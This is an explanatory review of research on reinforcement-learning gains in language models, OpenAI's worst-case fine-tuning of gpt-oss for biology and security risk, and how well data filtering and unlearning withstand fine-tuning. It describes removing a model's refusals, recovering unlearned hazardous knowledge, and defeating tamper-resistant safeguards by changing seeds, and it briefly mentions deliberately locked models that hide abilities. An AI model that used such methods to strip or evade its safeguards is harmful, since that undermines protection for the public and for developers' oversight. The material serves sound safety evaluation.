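ProRL v2, a successor to the 2025 model, is the clearest partial exception. Its entire gain on physics at its 8,000-token limit came from finishing answers within that limit. But Yang's definition of reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. If the starting model's failures on those problems also counted, ProRL v2 would have a net reach of 6.7 points, and no other model would exceed 2.1. It also solved two of Yang's five genuine physics cases. It trained for 3,000 steps, so longer training may matter, although the number of steps did not predict reach across the models.

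The evidence now supports a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim. In published experiments, most of the gain comes from using existing abilities more reliably or within a length limit. Training with rewards can also produce solutions that the starting model almost never finds, particularly by combining familiar steps, but these gains have been small outside specially designed tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems just beyond what the starting model can do. These studies tested models with up to 32 billion weights, so they do not show what much larger models could learn from much longer training.

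### Lucky and remembered answers

A high pass@k can overstate a model's ability, because some correct answers are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random on each try would have a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Reward-trained models give less varied answers, so guessing is likely to raise the starting model's pass@k more than theirs.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand some of the reasoning on grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had 25 such problems, and they found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. On equally difficult AIME problems, they found one for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case. Starting models also caught up with reward-trained ones on code tests, which are hard to pass by guessing. But Wen and colleagues cite another reward-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron,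 that kept its lead on a newer coding test at large k, so code does not settle the dispute either.

To check reasoning on a larger scale, Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They had another model judge solutions from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained-only model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reward-trained version. The pretrained-only model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the reward-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 when the reasoning was also checked, even with 1,024 attempts. Its lead was much smaller on MATH-500, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

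Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55. Correct reasoning then has an average advantage of 0.35 and flawed reasoning −0.35, before any rescaling, so training favours correct reasoning even though the grader only checks answers. This would fail if a flawed shortcut reached the right answer more often than sound reasoning did. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of its solutions still contained errors.

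The judge also makes mistakes, so Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some difficult cases by hand. They tested only one main pair of models. Their results weaken the claim that every solution was already available before training, but they don't show how many new solutions training added.

Memorised problems also distort the comparison, especially on MATH-500, where Wu and colleagues found signs of recall in Qwen models. A model that has memorised an answer is likely to produce it at least once in hundreds of attempts, so its pass@k will be high even if it cannot solve similar new problems. Training can then raise pass@1 by making recall more reliable. AIME 2025 gives a fairer comparison because it appeared after Qwen2.5, but it has only 30 problems, so the results are noisy.

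### Gains from uninformative rewards

In 2025 a further experiment cast doubt on many of the reported gains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The model's MATH-500 score started at 49.4% and rose by:

- 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers
- 24.1 points with rewards for matching a known wrong answer
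- 21.4 points with random rewards, given to half of all attempts
- 13.8 points with rewards for any answer in the requested box

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with the uninformative rewards. On AIME 2025, rewards for correct answers worked clearly better than the others, which changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the Qwen model's habit, acquired in pretraining, of reasoning by writing Python code that it cannot run. They show that with random rewards, clipping biases the model towards behaviour that is already common. GRPO usually clips its updates to limit how much each one can change a probability. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

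The increased use of code explains only part of the gain. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, raising the share with code to 90% would have brought the score to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points instead of 21. Even using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points. The model must also have become more accurate within each kind of answer, or better at presenting answers to the grader.

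The starting score may also have been too low. Chen and colleagues measured 64.5% for the same untrained model on the same test, 15 points above Shao and colleagues' starting score, using a different prompt and a grader that accepted the right answer in any box. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that prompt format can substantially shift the scores of Qwen's mathematics models, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several reported gains with the scores that simple prompts already achieved. Some of the apparent effect of random rewards could therefore come from underestimating the untrained model's score.

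The training may instead bring back memorised answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this explanation alongside clipping and general model strength. It notes that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test, which supports the memory explanation. Another study challenges both the memory and clipping explanations. It found gains in models outside the Qwen family and concluded that the clipping bias was too small to matter. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the review treats the question as open.

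Mao and colleagues have since used random rewards to test for latent capability. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model cannot learn the task from them. In their experiments, early pretraining checkpoints hardly improved with any rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some checkpoints from the middle stage of training also reached high accuracy with random ones. A large gain from random rewards is good evidence that the model already contained what it needed to answer, but that could be a memorised solution rather than a skill.

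### Judging whether an ability was latent

The clearest evidence of a latent ability is a base checkpoint that solves new problems, with sound reasoning, in some of its attempts before training. Such a model already has at least an unreliable version of the ability, so a later gain in pass@1 mostly measures how much training improved the model's reliability. A gain alone doesn't show that the ability was latent, because rewards can also teach a model to combine steps or finish within a length limit.

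Finding no successes is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a success is that it has one. The model may need more attempts than the evaluator can run, or it may be able to do each step but rarely complete all of them in one attempt. Deliberately locked models can have a pass@k of zero in practice on tasks they can do. If a reward training run starts with no successes and makes no progress, it therefore shows only that this run didn't bring out the ability, and good demonstrations still might.

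How useful an unreliable ability is depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a programmer with good tests can run it 64 times and will probably get a working program without further training. Someone who cannot check the answers gains much more from training that raises the success rate to 80%.

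## Worst-case tests by developers before release

Further training with reinforcement learning has raised open-weight models' scores in mathematics and ordinary programming by tens of points. In August 2025, OpenAI published a test in which it applied the same kind of training to gpt-oss in biology and computer security, to estimate how dangerous the model could become after release. Scores on some biology tests rose a lot, mostly because the model stopped refusing and had a web browser. Scores in computer security hardly changed.

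Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test at OpenAI, point out that a determined attacker may fine-tune the model first, so refusal rates don't measure the worst case.

### The assumed attacker

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (how much a model could speed up AI research). A model has High capability in one of these areas if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to that level in biology or cybersecurity.

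OpenAI did not fine-tune the model specifically for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues judged that it was far from High capability in this area and had already been trained on so many software and research tasks that more fine-tuning would add little. This is plausible, because the model as released solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same share as the best fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion weights. But OpenAI didn't measure what targeted training would have added.

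The attacker in the scenario has a seven-figure computing budget but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The cost of computing alone might not prevent the attacker from doing so. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At about $2 an hour, the rate implied by Olmo 3's costs, this would cost about $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The attacker would more likely lack the expertise, training data and preliminary experiments.

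OpenAI had an advantage over most attackers because it used the internal software it trains its own reasoning models with. But some groups could do more than the scenario allows. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator that reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from a much more capable checkpoint. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider such cases.

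### Refusal removal and specialist training

Wallace and colleagues built several versions of gpt-oss to distinguish willingness from ability. One version had only its refusals removed. It refused almost no unsafe requests and maintained its performance on general benchmarks. Other versions were also trained in biology or computer security. If one of these scored no higher than the first version, the specialist training had added nothing the test could detect.

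For biology, the developers trained the model with a web browser and specialist material, with extra training on its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Assembling some of this material required more expertise than a novice has. For computer security, they trained it on 264 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which players exploit a flaw in a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. They trained both versions with reinforcement learning and ran them at the model's highest reasoning setting.

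### Held-out tests and comparison models

Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level contest challenges out of training and used them only for the final score. They used a second held-out set to decide when to stop training. Because the model had a web browser and many contest solutions are online, they blocked the sites that carried them. They saw no sign that the model had cheated.

Published biology questions may also have been in the model's pretraining data, so OpenAI created a new test, TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online, with questions about what had gone wrong when a step failed. The scientists submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after a quality check. Twelve experts with doctorates answered one question per procedure to provide a human score.

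The main comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both areas. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had found a way around them. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would presumably be below High too. This reasoning assumes that OpenAI had judged o3 correctly and that the tests covered the skills that matter.

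To estimate the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. They used o3 and human experts as a guide to its absolute risk, meaning how dangerous it would be regardless of what else was available.

### Higher scores in biology

The fine-tuned model beat the experts on written questions but not on practical laboratory problems:

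| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (most common answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, mistakes in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

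The rise was largest for the long written answers, where the released model had scored zero because it refused. The other tests use mostly harmless questions, which the released model rarely refused, so removing refusals could raise those scores much less.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser, although they also report some increase in biological ability. The browser makes the result a less clear measure of latent capability, because the model may have looked up facts that its weights did not contain. This matters less for estimating harm, because an attacker can also use a browser.

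The extra practice with protocols did not bring the model up to the experts' level. This is more informative than most failures to improve because the training targeted that weakness. Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer some questions many times and took its most common answer, which did not help either.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on the other three tests. The one-point lead is doubtful because the paper's scores come from a near-final checkpoint, and when OpenAI tested the release version for the model card, o3 scored higher on the multiple-choice questions too.

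SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

In OpenAI's own comparisons with open-weight models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On the long written answers, its results were too close to those of all three rivals to tell apart. But on TroubleshootingBench, both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss did clearly better than the rivals, so gpt-oss had an advantage in troubleshooting before any malicious fine-tuning.

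### Little change in computer security

On the professional contest challenges, specialist training raised the score slightly, but by less than the margin of error. OpenAI measured success within 12 attempts (pass@12), and the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3.

The true uncertainty is larger than the published margin. Wallace and colleagues calculated the margin by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge, which accounts for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of challenges. They also call it a 95% interval, although the 5th and 95th percentiles they describe enclose only 90% of the results. The test therefore cannot rule out a modest real gain.

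They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where each model had to plan an operation and carry out every step. Without hints, every model scored 0%. The paper reports some success with hints, but the model card, which gives results for the release version, reports none. Without hints, the networks were too hard for the models of the time, so the scores cannot show whether fine-tuning helped, because a model that got further before failing would still have scored zero.

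Removing refusals and adding browsing produced most of the improvement in biology but helped little on security tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused a security task. The fine-tuned version did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time, mistakes with tools and giving up too early. Practice on security challenges did little to correct these weaknesses, which did not surprise Wallace and colleagues because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to use tools.

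They then tried several other ways to raise the score, such as having gpt-oss imitate successful attempts by an early version of o3, or having it propose several next actions at each step and choose among them. None added more than four percentage points. By contrast, Yang and colleagues gained 33 points on SWE-bench Verified by training a Qwen model on a stronger model's trajectories. The Qwen model had much less practice with tools beforehand and started from a much lower score, so it had more to learn from imitation.

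An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They fitted this curve to its scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for repeated attempts often failing for the same reason. With α = 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If p is 10% and α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only 100^0.5 = 10 independent ones, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the attempts were independent, it would be almost 100%.

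The estimate of 367 is rough. It extrapolates far beyond OpenAI's standard contest scores, which came from 16 attempts per challenge, and one caption in the paper links "hundreds" of attempts to a target of 50% instead of 75%. The formula also assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts. If more than a quarter of the challenges are too hard for it, no number of attempts will reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues add that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

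### Whether filtering had hidden some biology

OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. An attacker might therefore recover capability by training the model on the missing material. To see how much the reduction had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but was trained without the same reduction in biology data. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

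The two models scored about the same in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had little effect and that attackers may not quickly gain much by putting biology data back. However, o4-mini and gpt-oss also differ in other ways, and one of those differences could have hidden an effect. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model that differ only in the data, as other researchers have done in filtering experiments. The comparison also tests the effect of biology data in general more than that of the specific hazardous documents OpenAI removed. Wallace and colleagues write that restoring those documents might still raise the model's score.

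### How close the test came to the worst case

The results are still a lower bound. The specialist data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, the security training data covered contest puzzles but no newly discovered flaws in real software. The model also used a simple set of tools, and earlier studies had found that more elaborate scaffolds improve performance. The assumed attacker could put in the money and effort needed to improve both the data and the scaffold.

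Testing a near-final checkpoint instead of the release version introduced a smaller error. Wallace and colleagues report that the two had similar capabilities, and most conclusions are the same in the paper and the model card. But the two documents differ on whether hints helped with the networks and on which model scored highest on the multiple-choice biology test. A difference of a point or two between gpt-oss and its rivals is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable.

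Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, which makes their estimate of marginal risk more cautious. If a rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without fine-tuning, a fine-tuned rival would probably do better, and gpt-oss would add even less risk. The omission also leaves the rivals' absolute risk unmeasured. The study does not show how capable fine-tuning could make Kimi K2, which anyone worried about what attackers could do with open-weight models in 2025 would have needed to know.

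The largest uncertainty is how well the tests measure a model's ability to help with dangerous work, because most of them use harmless substitutes, such as finding a mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol. Low scores are reassuring because a model that cannot do this probably lacks a skill that a novice would need help with. High scores are harder to interpret, since answering written questions well does not prove that a model could guide a novice through months of practical work. The study did not measure whether people with access to the model accomplished more than people without it.

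### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before release. The reviewers submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. Several of these changed the experiment. For example, OpenAI added the practice with protocols and the new TroubleshootingBench questions after the reviewers saw early results from a version of the test on o4-mini.

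METR made 17 of the recommendations and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its six urgent ones. METR had also asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High capability, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but would not share them, and that the final decision also depends on threats and safeguards. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but without published criteria they cannot check how far either model was from High.

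By METR's account, o3 had already outscored the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A great deal could therefore depend on ProtocolQA, and METR reports that an earlier version of it had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the fault and reran all the models. TroubleshootingBench later provided some independent support for the ProtocolQA result, since o3 scored below the experts on it too.

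The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, although it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

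### Marginal and absolute risk

The paper gives marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases, because developers can do little about an open-weight model once it is public. If Kimi K2 can already help an attacker as much as gpt-oss could, withholding gpt-oss would not take that help away. Wallace and colleagues write in the original abstract that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude instead that the net new harm from the release is limited.

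A model's marginal risk depends partly on when it is released. When the test began, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open-weight comparison, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was somewhat ahead of it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released during the test and were about as good as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, which reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a problem. Suppose 60 points on some test would indicate serious danger, the best open-weight model scores 40, and each new release scores 3 points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully describe its marginal risk as small, yet the seventh new release scores 61. They therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that open-weight models do not reach High capability unnoticed through a series of small increases.

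Test scores can also miss part of the marginal risk. Two models with the same score may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and in how often they invent facts. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so people who cannot run a much bigger model of the same ability could run this one. The ranking also depends on the test. In a later comparison by NIST, the US standards agency, gpt-oss led Kimi K2 Thinking 49.5% to 40.0% on Cybench, a set of contest challenges, but trailed it 42.2% to 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which uses flaws in real software.

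### How the 2025 findings have aged

The conclusion that open-weight models were well below High in cybersecurity applies to the models of August 2025. NIST's AI centre and the UK AI Security Institute have since tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. OpenAI used different networks and counted only complete successes, so a model that stopped halfway would have scored zero. Counting steps lets evaluators detect improvement long before a model can complete an attack.

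Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks. As with gpt-oss, removing refusals would therefore have changed those scores little, and any further gain would have to come from better skills or tools.

Wallace and colleagues expected their verdict to become outdated. They warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High, and developers would then need new methods to release weights safely. The study's lasting contribution is its design, in which a developer trains the model as an attacker might, measures its ability separately from its refusals, and compares its performance with that of experts and models already available.

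### Disclosures for releases in 2026

Documents published with recent open-weight models provide uneven evidence about worst-case risk. On December 1, Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, a model that customers can run on their own hardware and customise with their own data. The announcement reports the released model's results in coding, science and professional work, which cannot show how fine-tuning would affect its hazardous capabilities. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to another Amazon model. Neither document reports results for a fine-tuned Ergo.

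Amazon's announcement also compares Ergo with Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from a French company. Mistral Large 4 solved 59.1% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a coding test, and Ergo solved 74.2%. These coding scores, published by a competitor, are not evidence of what Mistral did or did not test before release.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the company's tests, the model scored higher than any other on CyberGym, which measures how well models detect exploitable flaws. The delay indicates that Z.ai took the risk seriously, but neither the delay nor the score shows how much more capable the model could become with further training.

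Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before the model's open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the release version solved 81%, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%. The comparison with DeepSeek addresses marginal risk, and the difference between the two Kimi versions gives a rough idea of how much the removed material improves performance on the test.

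This differs from a malicious fine-tuning test because Moonshot compared two versions it trained itself. The 9.5-point difference does not measure how much work an outsider would need to close it. Specialist training might also achieve more than 90.5%, since Moonshot did not train the uncut version to maximise hacking ability.

The same test gives a reason not to generalise from the small security gain in gpt-oss. Kimi K3, the previous open-weight model, solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Further training therefore raised the score by about 48 points, even with the cyberattack material removed. That training probably cost far more than most outsiders could spend, and Moonshot had its own data and software. But anyone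 who judged K3's weights by their released score would have greatly underestimated what a well-funded developer could build from them.

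## Experiments on models with knowledge filtered out or removed

Suppose two models score no better than chance on a test about a company's private software library. The first learned the library in pretraining, but its developer later trained it to answer such questions badly. The second has never seen the library's documentation. Training on a few examples might restore the first model's score, because it only has to undo the later training. It could not bring the second model to the same score, because a few examples cannot describe hundreds of functions. The amount of training needed to bring an ability back is therefore evidence of whether the model still had it. This is the intuition behind excess description length.

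Developers who want an open-weight model to lack hazardous knowledge can filter the relevant documents out of its pretraining data, or pretrain on everything and then apply unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge. Either approach can bring the released model's score on a test of that knowledge close to what guessing would get. To compare the two approaches, researchers have fine-tuned both kinds of model and measured how quickly the score rises. Most have used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that experts designed as a fairly harmless stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

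### Unlearning after pretraining

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, and saved eight checkpoints for each method. With one more model that another group had published, they had 65 in all. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five techniques that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal state. The table shows the best checkpoint for four of the methods:

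| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio score | With the best prompt technique | With the best change to the model | Quality of long answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that RR had removed nearly all of the knowledge. The best prompt technique recovered about 5% of the gap between the score after RR and the original model's 70%, while the best change to the model recovered about 91%.

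Fine-tuning was especially effective. It raised the score by more than 30 points within 16 training steps (updates to the weights), using at most 128 examples, for every unlearning method that left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step added more than 25 points. At most 128 examples could hardly have taught the answers to a test with more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

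Some of the increase could come from better guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model could therefore gain about 20 points by learning this trick, but it would need knowledge to reach 66% or 71%.

TAR is the only method in the table that largely withstood the changes, but the model it produced could barely write a fluent answer. A model that has lost most of its general ability will also do badly on biology questions, so the result is weak evidence that TAR removed the hazardous knowledge specifically.

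The experiments are also relevant to closed models, whose users can change only the prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt techniques. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own prompt techniques, which most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of how much knowledge an unknown prompt might recover, but the exceptions show it is not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and other models may behave differently.

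### Filtering before pretraining

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini could not isolate the effect of filtering, because the models differed in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training several models from scratch and varying only how they filtered the data. Each model had the same design, 6.9 billion weights, and 550 billion tokens of training text.

The stronger filter removed every document that contained enough terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in the final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged, and it removed only 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

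Because guessing tricks work so well on WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. For the first, they kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. For the second, they never showed the model the options together and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer. On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, the unlearning method that Che and colleagues call RR. On the second, the filtered models scored at chance. Before any fine-tuning, then, filtering and unlearning looked about equally effective.

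O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text related to the filtered topics, over about 10,000 steps, and averaged the results of four runs. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training throughout, which the team describes as a more than tenfold improvement over unlearning.

Fine-tuning the models on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text cannot teach a model the missing biology, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must have been there already. This is some of the clearest evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

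The fine-tuning budget was large for this kind of experiment, but it was only about 0.06% of the tokens in the original training run. The strong filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage, assuming the removed documents were of average length. That is nearly 140 times the size of the fine-tuning data. Most of the removed text was probably harmless, but the experiment cannot show how the filtered models would respond to several billion tokens of relevant material.

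O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per processor-hour implied by Olmo 3's costs. The researchers expect the data to be a greater obstacle than the computing. Making the WMDP tests and their accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. But nobody has established how much effort it would take to build an effective dataset, and the protection that filtering gives depends on that effort.

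### What filtering did not prevent

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking still tended to fail, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, and combining them gave the best protection across the team's other tests. But none of the models resisted fine-tuning and the passage together.

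This matters for models with a web browser, such as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tested. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may gain little from having a model read it. But human experts are better than novices at finding and understanding sources. Casper and colleagues know of no study that tests whether a large model without knowledge of a field is also worse at searching for information about that field.

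Filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no precise information to be rude or comply with a harmful request, whereas a scientific fact usually comes from a small set of documents. Casper and colleagues add that filtering whole fields of science has produced more durable results than filtering niche topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

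O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the models learned enough about the style of the subject to guess better. The same could happen in a recovery test, so a small increase in a multiple-choice score does not necessarily mean that hazardous knowledge has returned.

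The models were also small and weak by current standards. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio and did not teach any of the models to follow instructions. A larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses, or work out missing facts from harmless information. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters.

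### How small changes alter apparent durability

Before *Deep Ignorance*, some researchers had reported that training after pretraining could make safeguards durable. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to withstand the range of fine-tuning tests its developers considered. They tried 28 attacks, some lasting up to 5,000 steps. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which aims to keep a model refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, the protected model still refused more than 90% of the test questions.

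Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests on the models the two teams had released. For RepNoise, they used the original code and settings but shuffled the training examples, which the original test had always presented in the same order. They ran each test five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. In two of the set-ups, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, changing only the seed was enough to defeat the protection in some tests.

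Qi and colleagues found that other minor changes also had large effects on the results, including using a different program to run the same training, slightly altering the training settings, and changing the template of the test prompts. A defence that looked durable in one laboratory could therefore fail in another that believed it was running the same test.

Average performance can be misleading, because someone trying to break a safeguard can repeat a failed run. An attack that works 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of working at least once in five independent runs. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested. They compare such limited claims to the rating of a household safe, which may mean only that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

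An appendix to the RepNoise paper had already reported that the defence was sensitive to the random seed. Under otherwise identical conditions, it held for three passes over the data with one seed and failed after one pass with another. The main results are for a single standard seed, and the paper lists the sensitivity as a limitation.

In November 2026, the ranking of defences could still depend on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with BECON, a newer defence, on a score where lower means less harmful. In one set-up, RepNoise looked much better with the first seed, scoring 15.7 against BECON's 27.5. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times. Averaged over all three seeds, RepNoise scored 32.3 and BECON 25.6, reversing the original ranking. In a second set-up, RepNoise's lead with the first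 seed was even larger, but the averages were almost equal.

Independent tests have generally found less resistance to fine-tuning than developers' own tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that the best independently confirmed resistance for methods applied after pretraining was several hundred steps, although developers often report resistance to thousands of examples. The 10,000-step result for filtering also comes from the team that built the filter. It fits the theory better than the claims for TAR and RepNoise did, because the filtered models never had the knowledge, but outside researchers should still try to overcome the resistance.

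### Recovery curves and the tamper-resistance integral

A recovery curve plots a model's score on the ability that the developer tried to remove against the amount of fine-tuning so far. The curve should rise steeply at first and level off near the original model's score if the model still has the knowledge, and rise slowly if the model has to learn it from the new data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a useful reference because they never learned the subject. An unlearned model that recovers much faster than they do has probably kept some of the knowledge.

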